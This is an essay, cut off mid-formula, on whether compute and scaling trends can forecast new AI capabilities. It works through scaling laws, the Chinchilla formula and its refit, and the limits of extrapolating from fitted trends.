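# Trivial and non-trivial forecasting of AI: can compute and scaling trends anticipate new capabilities?

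## Forecasting AI from compute: the basic ideas

Forecasting AI capabilities means predicting what AI systems will be able to do, and roughly when. Much of it starts from compute, the computing power that developers use to build a system. Compute is a convenient starting point because it can be measured and has grown at a fairly steady rate for over a decade. Systems built with more of it have also tended to be better. Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, an overview page from a research organisation that tracks these trends, states that more compute, power and data have "consistently led to better performance". That statement doesn't specify which tasks systems get better at, which is usually what a forecaster wants to know.

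In 2016 the computer scientist Andrew Ng published a table in the Harvard Business Review of what AI could and could not do. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, listed abilities missing from the table: question answering, reading comprehension, image generation, programming and mathematics. By 2025 these were the abilities people most associated with AI.

Ng was describing the systems of his day, so it would be unfair to call the table a failed forecast. Lynch (2017), reporting on Ng's talk at Stanford, mentions web search, advertising, loan approvals and estimates of how long a pizza will take. Ng called AI "still extremely limited" compared with human intelligence, but he also said he had a hard time thinking of an industry that it would not transform within several years. The two remarks are consistent if one expects the existing kind of AI to spread everywhere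 without changing much.

A forecaster with only the data of 2016 could have predicted some of AI's later progress. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) pointed to regular trends in computer hardware and in AI performance at games, computer vision and a standard class of logic problems. Anyone could have extended those trends to predict stronger game players and more accurate image recognition, but extending them further would not have shown whether AI would be able to write essays or computer programs.

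And yet people in 2016 could name these tasks perfectly well. Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 machine learning researchers in May and June of that year and asked them, among other things, when AI would reach 32 milestones. The median estimate was about 7 years for answering easily searchable factual questions better than an expert, about 8 for writing simple algorithms in the programming language Python, and just under 10 for a school history essay that would earn high grades. Mathematics looked much further off: 34 years to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a contest for university students, and 43 to prove publishable theorems routinely. (In 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal level on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. That is a different contest, but the Putnam estimate now looks decades too late.)

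Ng's table therefore doesn't prove that nobody could have thought of these abilities. But the survey's milestones came from interviews with researchers and its dates from the respondents' judgement, and neither came from extrapolating a curve. This is roughly the difference between trivial and non-trivial forecasts. A trivial forecast extends a system's past states along relations that the forecaster assumes will stay fixed ("trivial" does not mean easy or worthless here). A non-trivial forecast must allow for some factor that was negligible or absent in the data behind it.

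### What goes into a model, and what people measure

The systems in question are mostly language models. A language model is a very large network of simple calculating units, and adjustable numbers called weights set the strengths of the connections between them. During training, the model receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token, which is a word or a fragment of a word. An algorithm compares the prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. This process repeats over an immense amount of text.

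Loss is the average size of that error, so lower is better. Developers also compute it on text they kept out of the training data, to check that the model has learned something general and hasn't merely memorised. Loss measures how well a model predicts text overall, so a reader who learns that it has dropped slightly has no obvious way to tell what the model can now do.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers with decimal points. Writers also use FLOPS or FLOP/s for operations per second, which measures a machine's speed. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the second *International AI Safety Report*, a review by over 100 experts, that the largest training runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP. A machine performing a billion billion operations per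 second would need about three years to do that many.

A scaling law is a formula that relates loss, or some other score, to compute, model size or the amount of data. Researchers fit it to results from many models, and it is a "law" only in the sense that the pattern has held so far. It is useful because a developer can train a series of small, cheap models, fit the curve, and estimate how well a far more expensive model will perform before paying for it.

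Few people care about loss for its own sake, so researchers also test models on tasks. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule, such as several hundred doctoral-level science questions. A model's result on a benchmark is called its task score. Researchers can run each new model on the same benchmark, which gives forecasters a series of scores to fit a trend line to.

A modern model's training begins with pre-training, in which it learns to predict text on a vast scale. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on a narrower set of examples, such as medical images or well-conducted conversations, to make it better at a particular kind of work. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs and receives a reward for good ones and a penalty for bad ones. The reward sometimes reflects what human raters prefer and sometimes comes from a program that checks the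 answer, which is possible for many problems in mathematics and coding.

Test-time compute is the computation a trained model uses while answering. A model uses more of it when it writes out a long series of intermediate steps before answering than when it answers at once. The same model can therefore perform better or worse depending on how much test-time compute its user allows, which makes it hard to summarize the model's performance with a single score.

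Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lowers the compute needed for a given level of performance. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates it by finding the first model to reach some level of capability and then looking for later models that reach the same level with less training compute. Because of algorithmic progress, a model trained with less compute can outperform one trained with more. Bengio and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5 but does better on a range of benchmarks.

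### The chain behind a compute-based forecast

A forecast from compute has to assume that compute will grow, that loss will fall as compute grows, that task scores will rise as loss falls, and that useful abilities will follow as task scores rise. Each of these assumptions needs its own test, but people often skip the middle steps and infer useful abilities directly from growth in compute.

The growth of compute depends more on budgets than on any law of technology. According to Bengio and colleagues, compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, and the analyses they review suggest that chip manufacturing and energy could support that rate until around 2030. But the compute for a single leading training run already costs around $500 million, and projections for the next generation range from $1 billion to $10 billion. If the expected revenue does not materialize, companies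 may stop paying for this growth, and further progress would then depend much more on better methods.

Outsiders also often don't know how much compute was used to train a system. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compiled a record of 62 systems. Of the 27 closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private, 19 have no public estimate of training compute, including every closed system from 2026. The sample doesn't cover every system, but closed systems are among the ones that forecasters most want to place on the curve.

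The relation between compute and loss is unusually regular, which is why developers invest so much money based on it, but it holds only under certain conditions. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez et al., 2022) compares model size, data and length of training to the ingredients of a chemical reaction: if one runs short, adding more of the others achieves little. A forecast that assumes more compute therefore also assumes enough data to go with it. Loss also has a floor, because text is never fully predictable.

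The relationship between loss and task scores is weaker. Loss is an average over a huge variety of text, and any particular task accounts for only a small part of it. The average can improve because the model has learned more facts, better grammar, or some arithmetic, and the average doesn't show which. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, where a seasonal average is much easier to predict than a given day. Larger models do tend to improve across many tasks, but performance on a particular task can stay flat for years or improve suddenly.

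Even if a forecaster also gets the task score right, the score may not correspond to something a person could use. Bengio and colleagues note that a score of 90% on a programming benchmark does not imply that a model can build working software, and they describe the relation between benchmarks and real-world performance as poorly understood. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) give two familiar reasons for this gap in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models mostly drafted and researchers then checked. The first is that test questions leak into training data. The second is that developers who aim at a particular test may raise the score without improving the ability it was meant to measure.

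"Useful abilities" here means that at least one system can do a kind of task with a stated reliability. Whether hospitals or law firms adopt the system is a separate forecast, and so is the effect of adoption on wages or productivity. Sarma and colleagues illustrate how these forecasts get confused with a researcher who predicts human-level general AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045, who could both be right.

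Writers sometimes go straight from compute to capabilities, leaving out the steps in between. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025), for example, reasons that because loss is predictable from training compute, compute has served as a reasonable proxy for AI capabilities. This may be fine as a rule of thumb, but the predictability of loss supports only the link from compute to loss. A proxy for capabilities also needs the links from loss to scores and from scores to abilities. The same paper adds that a measure that ignores test-time compute, which it calls inference compute, risks understating a model's real-world impact.

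The newer inputs enter the chain at different points. Algorithmic progress changes how much a model can achieve with a given amount of compute. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can raise task scores without a matching fall in next-token loss, and test-time compute can raise them without changing the weights. Someone who tracked only pre-training compute and loss, even perfectly, could therefore miss a large improvement in what models do. According to Bengio and colleagues, improvements since January 2025 have increasingly come from post-training and test-time compute.

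### Three questions that forecasts run together

"Can compute predict AI progress?" is at least three questions, and arguments about it often go unresolved because people are answering different ones.

One question is how much better AI systems will get overall. Loss on a broad body of text and average scores across many benchmarks are both relevant. A good answer might be a number with an error range, and it need not name any task.

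Another question is which specific tasks models will get better at, and when, such as writing correct Python or winning a mathematics contest. Someone first has to list the tasks, as Grace and colleagues did with their milestones, and decide what counts as success on each. A forecaster can be right about the overall trend and badly wrong about particular tasks. Likewise, a sudden jump on one task does not refute a smooth trend in the average.

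The remaining question is what a model can do at tasks nobody has yet listed. It arises even for models that already exist, because their makers can test only the tasks they think of. Ganguli and colleagues describe AI Dungeon, a video game whose makers fine-tuned GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, for fantasy role-play. With the right inputs, players got the model to talk about anything they liked, because it had kept GPT-3's general abilities. A test suite for fantasy role-play would not have revealed this.

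The problem is worse for future models. *On the Unexpected Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) distinguishes predicting which abilities a model of a given size and training set will develop from predicting all the abilities such models could ever develop. It mentions natural evolution as a process that keeps producing new capacities without reaching a bound. If language models were at all like that, no checklist could be complete. A forecaster could still assign some probability to important abilities appearing outside the list, but couldn't draw a trend line for an ability nobody has thought of, because there would be no measurements of it. Erdil's own remedy is to reason from how hard tasks are rather than from what AI does now.

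Whether a capability counts as named or unlisted also depends on who drew up the list. In 2016, Ng's table omitted programming, but the survey by Grace and colleagues included it and gave a date of about 2024 for simple AI programmers. Someone who had read only the table would have been completely surprised by AI programmers.

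## What separates a trivial forecast from a non-trivial one

A trivial forecast extends a formula that holds for existing data to new cases without changing it. For example, a forecaster might measure a model's average score y at several levels of training compute x, fit a formula y = f(x), and use the same f to predict y at a larger x. The formula can be a straight line or much more complicated. Predicting the next solar eclipse is also trivial in this sense, because astronomers apply unchanging laws of motion to known positions.

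A non-trivial forecast allows for y = f(x) + g(x, z), where g is an extra term that was smaller than the measurement error at every point in the data, and z is anything other than x that g might depend on. The data are consistent with g being zero, but also with many other choices of g, which give very different values of y at larger x. Evidence about g has to come from elsewhere, such as a theory of the system or a separate experiment.

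Neither label is a standard term in forecasting. The closest established term for a trivial forecast is extrapolation, which *Forecasting by Extrapolation* (Armstrong, 1984) defines as methods that use only the past values of a series. Extrapolation is a little narrower than trivial forecasting, since the astronomers also use the laws of motion. One way to look for g is to reason from task difficulty, as Erdil recommends for AI, using considerations such as the resource use of the human brain and the cost of reward signals.

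Trivial forecasts are often the best ones available. Armstrong (2001), in *Extrapolation for Time-Series and Cross-Sectional Data*, calls extrapolation reliable, objective and inexpensive, and says that people use it widely to forecast inventories, production, and some long-term trends such as population. A textbook chapter, *Zeroth and First Order Forecasting*, gives an everyday example. A student estimates problem by problem that a homework assignment will take seven hours, although the last three took between 12 and 16. This estimate uses more detailed reasoning than a forecast based on the past times, but it's probably worse, because the past times already include whatever the student forgot to count. Anyone who proposes a g should therefore have a reason for it.

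### How far the data protect a forecast

Compare the curves y = x and y = x + 0.000001x³.

| x | y = x | y = x + 0.000001x³ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10.001 | 1.0001 |
| 100 | 100 | 101 | 1.01 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,010,000 | 101 |

A forecaster whose data stop at x = 10 and are accurate to 0.1% can't tell these curves apart, because the curves differ by only 0.01% at x = 10. They differ by a factor of 2 at x = 1,000 and by a factor of about 100 at x = 10,000. Repeating the measurements about a hundred times would reduce a random error of 0.1% to 0.01%, which is still as large as the difference the forecaster is looking for.

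A more careful fit may not help much either. Suppose the data reach x = 100 and the forecaster notices that the curve has begun to bend, with y now growing roughly as x^1.02. Extending that trend to x = 10,000 gives about 11,000, while the true value is 1,010,000. The forecaster has detected the hidden term but mistaken it for a slightly steeper slope. Armstrong concluded from 25 years of research that sophisticated extrapolation techniques had brought negligible gains in accuracy. He was reviewing short-range forecasts, where a hidden term has little room to grow, so hidden terms probably don't explain his finding. At long range, they would be an additional reason for sophisticated techniques to bring little gain.

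The example generalizes. Let x₀ be the edge of the data, and let δ be the largest share of the known term that the hidden term could have had there without anyone noticing. Suppose this share grows as the power q of x. At any larger x the share is then at most

δ · (x/x₀)^q

and the hidden term can equal the known one when this reaches 1, which happens at

x = x₀ · δ^(−1/q).

In the example the hidden term is a cube and the known term is a straight line, so their ratio grows as the square of x and q is 2. At x₀ = 10 the share is 0.01%, and the formula gives 100 times x₀, or 1,000, in agreement with the table. With a more ordinary accuracy of 1%, the hidden term could catch up at only ten times x₀. Here are the multiples of x₀ for some other cases:

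| Share that could go unnoticed at x₀ | q = 1 | q = 2 | q = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| 1% | 100 | 10 | 4.6 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 32 | 10 |

Most forecasters would want an error much smaller than a factor of 2. If they can tolerate an error of 10%, then with δ = 1% and q = 2, the data keep the error within that limit only up to about 3.2 times x₀.

Bengio and colleagues estimate that compute for the largest AI models grows fivefold a year, or tenfold in about 17 months. If a hidden term had q = 2 in compute, measurements accurate to 1% would rule out a doubling of the forecast quantity only over that tenfold increase. If q were ½, the same measurements would rule out a doubling over a 10,000-fold increase, which would take almost six years.

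Nobody knows q for a term that nobody has measured. The bound also assumes that the hidden term grows smoothly. A term that stays at exactly zero until x crosses some threshold can't be detected in the earlier data, however accurate they are. And if the term depends on z, then z can rise sharply while x barely changes, as when developers let models use far more test-time compute on each answer. But the bound doesn't show that a hidden term exists. A trivial forecast at a hundred times the range of the data may be exactly right, but the forecaster needs some reason beyond the data to expect that.

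### Three grades of novelty

Some hidden terms are stranger than others, and a forecaster can do more about the familiar ones.

In the mildest case, only the parameters of a known relation change. For example, y = ax is still a straight line, but its slope changes from a to a′. The extra term g is then (a′ − a)x, and z is whatever caused the change.

The best-known example comes from Robert Lucas's *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), whose argument economists now call the Lucas critique. In the data of earlier decades, unemployment tended to be lower when inflation was higher, partly because people didn't expect the inflation. If a government accepts permanently higher inflation to keep unemployment down, firms and workers come to expect it and allow for it in prices and wages, and the gain in employment fades. Lucas's general point was that such relations reflect decisions people made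 under the policies of their time, so a new policy can change the relations.

Something similar could happen to AI trends. A curve of performance against compute partly reflects how companies chose to use their compute, given what chips cost and which methods had worked. If chips became scarce, companies might put more effort into better data or smaller models, and the curve's old constants would no longer fit new results.

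A known factor can cause a bigger surprise if it was negligible in the data and then grows. The forecaster can at least name it, ask how large it could become, and look for experiments that vary it. The bound above is most useful here, because a forecaster who knows the factor may also have some idea of q.

The hardest case is a factor that nobody had conceived of. People have vaguely imagined almost everything, so "conceived" needs some standard. A reasonable one, from the LessWrong discussion *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff*, is to describe a scenario in enough detail to single it out and to give it a meaningful probability. One participant there argues that, by this standard, it is a lot to ask of early writers on AI risk to have anticipated the current paradigm of large language models. An unconceived factor can be a combination of well-known parts. Language models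 and large collections of web text were both familiar before GPT-3, but few people had expected that combining them at scale would produce what it did.

How trivial a forecast is also depends on who makes it. One person may never have thought of a factor that another has considered and judged too small to matter.

### Machines that change as they run

Cybernetics, the study of control and feedback, had already applied the words "trivial" and "non-trivial" to machines. Von Foerster (2003) defines a trivial machine as one that always does to its input what it did the first time. For example, a machine that adds 2 always turns 5 into 7. He also describes a machine that replaces each of four letters with another. There are 24 ways to rearrange four letters, but an observer needs only four trials, one for each letter, to find out which the machine uses.

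A non-trivial machine has an internal state that changes with each operation, so the same input can produce a different output next time. This makes the machine extremely hard to figure out from the outside. Von Foerster describes a small one with four inputs, four outputs and four internal states. His colleague Ross Ashby gave it to graduate students and told them to find out by morning how it worked. They were still filling in tables at six o'clock, and Ashby then told them that there were 10^126 possibilities.

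Such a machine is deterministic. Fischer (2014) points out that the Enigma, the German cipher machine of the Second World War, works in the same way. Each keystroke turns one or more rotors, which changes the wiring for the next letter. The letters look random to an outsider, but someone who knows the wiring and the settings can work out each one.

An observer can sometimes predict a machine's output without understanding the machine. If a machine takes the square root of any positive number, then the square root of the result, and so on, its outputs approach 1. Someone who had watched it for a while could forecast the next output very accurately, but couldn't infer that the machine was taking square roots, because, as von Foerster notes, repeated fourth or tenth roots also lead to 1. An AI trend may likewise continue for years and support good trivial forecasts without showing which of several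 possible mechanisms produces it, and those mechanisms may produce different results when conditions change.

Zero is different because its square root is 0, so a machine that starts there stays there, and its record looks perfectly stable. But a starting value of one millionth, an extreme example of a negligible factor that grows, becomes 0.001 after one step, about 0.65 after five, and about 0.99 after ten.

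A machine like this can't produce anything outside its set of outputs. A four-letter machine prints one of four letters, however many internal states it has. Von Foerster also gives the example of a schoolboy who shows non-trivial behaviour by answering "green" when asked for 2 times 3. Fischer argues that the non-trivial machine doesn't account for human spontaneity in general, and the fixed set of outputs seems to me a good illustration of why.

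A forecaster who meets a factor they hadn't thought of is like a teacher who listed only numbers as possible wrong answers and then received an answer that wasn't a number.

### Looking for a past that resembles the present

One can also forecast without fitting a formula, by finding an earlier moment that closely resembles the present and predicting that what followed it will happen again. This is called the method of analogues. In *Forecasting in Light of Big Data*, Hosni and Vulpiani (2017) work out how long a record of the past it requires.

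Suppose D numbers describe the state of a system, and a past state counts as similar if each of its numbers matches the present one to within a fraction ε. The probability of finding the system in a similar state is proportional to ε^D, so the average time until it returns to one is proportional to ε^(−D). At a precision of 1%, each extra dimension makes that average time a hundred times longer. In a simplified climate model, about 100 past states were enough to find a 1% match when the effective dimension was about 3.1, but at least a billion were needed when it was about 6.6. The formula predicts that ratio well, since the dimension rose by 3.5 and 100^3.5 is ten million.

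Tides are chaotic, meaning that small differences tend to grow, yet the method works for them because only a few variables effectively govern their behavior. Hosni and Vulpiani therefore think the main obstacle is usually a shortage of good matches rather than chaos.

The forecaster may also not know which variables describe the state, a difficulty closer to the problem of hidden terms. Two moments can match on every measured variable and still differ in something that matters. Hosni and Vulpiani cite the physicists Onsager and Machlup, who asked how one can know whether one has included enough variables. The mathematician Floris Takens's method can sometimes reconstruct the missing variables from a long record of a single quantity, but the forecaster must already know that the system is deterministic, and in practice the method fails beyond about five or six dimensions.

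Forecasting from past analogues is even less promising for AI. The theorem that guarantees a return to similar states applies to systems that stay within a bounded range, but training compute has kept growing, so no earlier year resembles the present one in compute. A forecaster can look for analogues in the history of other technologies, but then has to argue that they are similar in the ways that matter.

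### Generalising into a new dimension

*Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (Ord, 2024) uses the term "hyperpolation" for predicting what happens when a variable that has never changed in the data does change. Suppose all the data come from places along a straight road. Interpolation estimates a value between those places, extrapolation estimates one further along the road, and hyperpolation estimates one off the road.

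The formal definition uses weighted sums of the data points in which the weights add up to 1. Estimating the value at a new point is interpolation if the point equals such a sum with no negative weights, extrapolation if every such sum needs a negative weight, and hyperpolation if no such sum gives the point.

Ord's distinction between extrapolation and hyperpolation differs from the distinction between trivial and non-trivial forecasts. The cubic term in the earlier example depended only on x, so forecasting it counts as extrapolation, but the forecast is non-trivial. A forecast requires hyperpolation when z had a single value throughout the data and the forecaster asks about a different value.

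The simplest way to hyperpolate is to assume the new dimension makes no difference, which Ord writes as f(x, y) = f(x). In a trivial forecast, the forecaster assumes this about every variable left out. Forecasters can easily do so without noticing, because a variable that has never changed probably isn't in their spreadsheet.

A curve sometimes gives us reason to favour one of the surfaces that could contain it. Ord's example is f(x) = cos(√(x² + 400)), which looks like a wave with a slightly odd middle. Since 400 is 20², replacing it with y² gives cos(√(x² + y²)), a surface of circular ripples like those around a stone dropped in a pond. The original curve is a slice through this surface 20 units from the centre. The surface has a simpler formula than the slice, which is a reason to believe in it, though Ord adds that infinitely many other surfaces always fit the curve.

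The lesson for a forecaster is to look at the constants in a fitted formula and ask what could change them. But a curve fitted to noisy benchmark scores is unlikely to contain a hint as clear as the 400.

Ord points out that adding a variable in this way works only if it was constant in all the data. Otherwise, some of the effect that the forecaster attributes to x may come from the omitted variable. This is a serious problem for AI, where compute and training methods improved over the same years. A curve that relates the scores of successive models to their compute includes the effects of both. It can predict well while the two keep improving together, and go wrong when one slows down.

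In a discussion of human creativity, Ord remarks that one or two steps in a new direction may be enough to extrapolate from. By the same reasoning, a forecast about z is no longer hyperpolation once there are a few measurements at different values of z.

The philosopher Karl Popper gave a more general reason for pessimism in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He argued that the growth of knowledge strongly affects the course of history, but nobody can predict by scientific methods what people will discover, because anyone who could state tomorrow's discovery today would already have made it. So nobody can predict history to the extent that it depends on such discoveries. The usual illustration is that someone in the Stone Age who predicted the invention of the wheel in any detail would have had to explain what a wheel was, and so would have invented it.

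This is a good argument about the content of discoveries, but it doesn't rule out other forecasts. One can predict that somebody will solve a problem without knowing the solution. The researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2016 estimated when AI would write simple Python programs, without needing to know how such AI would work. Popper himself accepted predictions of what will happen under stated conditions, such as those of economic theory. A forecaster can also count how often major surprises have occurred and allow for more of them without knowing what they will be.

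### Does the distinction depend on the choice of variables?

Every forecast holds something fixed. Counting past surprises assumes that they will keep coming at about the same rate. Lucas wanted economists to model people's decisions, on the assumption that their underlying preferences would remain stable when policy changed. And anyone who writes y = f(x) + g(x, z) can call the whole right-hand side h(x, z) and keep h fixed. This turns the non-trivial forecast into a trivial one with two variables, so the distinction seems to be a matter of notation.

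Von Foerster's work supports this objection. He shows that one can write an external control u on a machine D either as a label, Dᵤ(x), so that the machine seems to change, or as an ordinary variable, D(x, u), so that a single machine seems to have two inputs. In a lecture in *Disorder/Order*, von Foerster (1984) goes further and claims that order itself depends on the language used to describe it. His example is the sequence 8, 5, 4, 9, 1, 7, 6, 3, 2, 0, which looks random, although the English names of the digits are in alphabetical order. Fischer similarly holds that the boundary of a system depends on the observer.

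Counting variables differently can change whether a forecast is labelled trivial. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argue in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* that in data with more than 100 dimensions, a new example almost never lies among the old ones in the way interpolation requires. By that standard, almost everything a modern AI model does would be extrapolation, yet such models often do well on new examples. If every new circumstance made a forecast non-trivial, all forecasts would be non-trivial, since at least the date is always new. The definition therefore requires a term that affects y, so novelty in z doesn't make a forecast non-trivial if y doesn't depend on z.

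The objection is right that a forecast is trivial or non-trivial only relative to some data and some list of variables. But once a forecaster has stated these, whether z varied in the data and whether its effect was large enough to measure are questions of fact. Writing D(x, u) in place of Dᵤ(x) adds no measurements at new values of u. The Enigma operator's advantage over the enemy also came from information, namely the settings in the operator's code book.

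The choice of language isn't arbitrary either, because it leads to predictions that can fail. Suppose somebody has seen only 8, 5, 4, 9, 1 and knows that each digit appears once. Arithmetic suggests no obvious continuation. Someone who notices that the English names are in alphabetical order will correctly predict 7, because "seven" comes first among the remaining digits. Von Foerster may be right that people invent the languages, but the next digit doesn't depend on which language they choose.

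Weather forecasting is a practical example of the same thing. In the early twentieth century, Lewis Fry Richardson proposed to predict the weather by solving the physical equations of the atmosphere. His equations were correct, but as Hosni and Vulpiani explain, they also described fast waves that were unimportant to the weather and made the calculation impractical. John von Neumann and Jule Charney later made the forecasts workable by using equations that left these waves out. Both theory and observations justified leaving them out, even though the waves were real.

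"Negligible" is still somewhat vague, because it depends on how accurate the measurements are. A term hidden by noise in one dataset may be obvious in another. Forecasters can reduce the vagueness by reporting the range of x, the size of their errors, and which other factors stayed constant. Readers can then work out roughly what conditions the data cover, and they have more reason to trust a trend that persisted while other factors changed a great deal.

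## From compute to loss: where extrapolation works best

### How fast training compute grows

Developers have increased the compute used to train their largest models four- to fivefold a year since 2010, according to Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*. The study, which Google DeepMind commissioned, examines what would happen if current trends continued to the end of the decade. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compared the growth in compute with improvements in chip efficiency and concluded that it came mainly from companies buying more chips.

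Over five years, fourfold annual growth multiplies compute by about 1,000 and fivefold annual growth by about 3,100. Different starting dates could explain most of the gap between two published forecasts for 2030. Epoch AI expects the largest models of 2030 to use 1,000 times the compute of the leading models at the time of its study, while Bengio and colleagues, in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, cite a possible 125-fold increase. At fivefold annual growth, compute increases 125-fold in three years and 1,000-fold in a little over four.

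The supply of AI chips is growing more slowly than training compute. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The computing capacity of the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months, or about 3.3-fold a year. Training compute can outpace both for a while because a leading training run occupies only about 2.5% of the installed capacity of leading AI chips. If that capacity grew 2.3-fold a year, as Epoch AI expects, and training compute kept growing four- to fivefold, a single run would need all of those chips after roughly five to seven years.

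### A formula for loss

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found that loss follows power laws in model size, amount of data and training compute. In a power law, multiplying one quantity by ten always multiplies the other by a fixed factor. Some of the paper's trends spanned more than seven orders of magnitude.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, combined size and data in one formula. They trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and fitted

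L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the predicted loss, N is the number of model parameters (weights), and D is the number of tokens in the training text. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text. A/N^α is the extra loss due to the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss due to the limited text. A and B set the size of these extra losses, while α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow.

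Here is the calculation for a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, using the published constants:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/(7 × 10^10)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 × 10^12)^0.28

L ≈ 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

A loss of 1.94 means the model gives the actual next token a probability of about 14%, as a geometric average over the text. Even at the floor of 1.69, this probability would be only about 18%.

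Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes C ≈ 6ND operations. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make its prediction, and training takes about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. A developer with a fixed amount of compute can therefore train a larger model only by using less text.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their formula on this choice. The formula predicts a loss of about 1.99 for DeepMind's Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. They used roughly the same compute to train Chinchilla, the model in the calculation above, with a quarter of the parameters and over four times as much text. Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher on all 19 collections of text in a standard test set, although its larger training set may have included some of the test text. It also scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of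 exam-like questions in 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0%.

Kaplan and colleagues had recommended increasing model size faster than data. With ten times the compute, they would have made the model 5.5 times as large and used 1.8 times as much text, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues would have increased both by a factor of about 3.2. Part of the disagreement came from the learning rate, which controls how strongly each error changes the weights. Developers usually lower it gradually over a run. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every model, so when they measured the loss partway through, the learning rate was still too high and the loss was higher than it would have been in a run planned for that length.

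The schedule never varied in the data, so the data couldn't show that it mattered. The mistake was expensive because several developers trained very large models on only about 300 billion tokens. But the mistake concerned how to allocate compute, and the finding that loss falls smoothly with scale still held.

### Same measurements, different constants

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce the formula. They recovered 245 of the original measurements from a published graph by reading the position and colour of each dot. They excluded five outliers and fitted the formula to the other 240.

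| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| α | 0.34 | 0.348 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.4 |
| β | 0.28 | 0.366 |
| Loss at 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Loss at 1 trillion parameters, 20 trillion tokens | 1.80 | 1.88 |

The constants for the data term look very different, but the two versions' predicted losses for Chinchilla differ by only 0.03. The larger model in the table would take about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, around the scale of today's largest runs, and the difference there grows to 0.08. That is a lot, because the new constants put this model's loss only 0.06 above the new floor, so the loss predicted with the old constants falls below it.

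The errors arose because Hoffmann and colleagues' fitting program had poorly chosen settings and stopped too early, and because their paper rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset. Their error bars were also far too narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that that much precision would have required about 600,000 training runs.

The recommended ratio of training tokens to parameters held up better than the constants. The original constants imply about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, but Hoffmann and colleagues used 20, in line with two other methods in their paper, and the refit also gives about 20. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that the best ratio hardly depends on the compute budget because the exponents α and β are nearly equal.

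Predicting the loss itself is harder. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula fits all of Hoffmann and colleagues' data well, but that when it is fitted only to the smaller models, it predicts the larger ones poorly, with errors that grow with the gap in compute. *Skaling* (2026) proposes another formula, which had smaller extrapolation errors in most of the paper's tests. Researchers therefore haven't settled on a formula even for loss, the most predictable quantity in the chain.

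A large advantage of loss forecasts is that they are not very sensitive to errors in the compute forecast. Under the refitted constants, a developer who uses ten times more compute, allocated optimally, removes only about a third of the remaining distance between the loss and its floor. The threefold gap between the five-year compute forecasts above would change that distance by about 18%.

### What has to stay fixed

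The formula has only two inputs, N and D. The constants reflect everything else about the training, so a developer who changes the data, the architecture or the training recipe may need new constants.

The floor E depends on the text. Chinchilla's loss per byte on code from GitHub was about half its loss on a collection of books, because code is more predictable. A model with a lower loss on different text is therefore not necessarily better.

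The best balance between model size and data seems to depend less on the choice of text. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) notes that for Gopher's compute budget, Hoffmann and colleagues' formula gives a best size of 40 billion parameters on their own data, while a different method gives 73 billion on C4, a public collection of web text. Most of this difference probably came from the faulty fit, since Besiroglu and colleagues' constants give about 72 billion for the original data. Hoffmann and colleagues also found similar exponents on C4 and on GitHub code. They warned, however, that their runs had gone through the training data less than once, and repeating the same text many times could change the relation.

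Kaplan and colleagues found that a network's width and depth had little effect on loss within a wide range, but changing the type of model can matter much more. Most language models write one token after another, while diffusion language models start from masked or scrambled text and fill it in over several rounds. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) finds similar exponents for the two types, but recommends 2.2 to 6.7 times more data for diffusion models than Hoffmann and colleagues' rule does, with a correspondingly smaller model. Someone who applied the older rule to a diffusion model would predict the direction of the curve correctly but make the model too large and train it on too little data.

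The training recipe includes the learning rate schedule. Hoffmann and colleagues found clearly worse results when the schedule was more than 25% longer than the run. A small mistake like this can make a large model end with a higher loss than forecast, even when the scaling law is correct.

### The forecasts for GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes an unusually direct test. Before GPT-4 had finished training, OpenAI predicted its final loss from models with at most one ten-thousandth of its compute. The company fitted

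L(C) = aC^b + c

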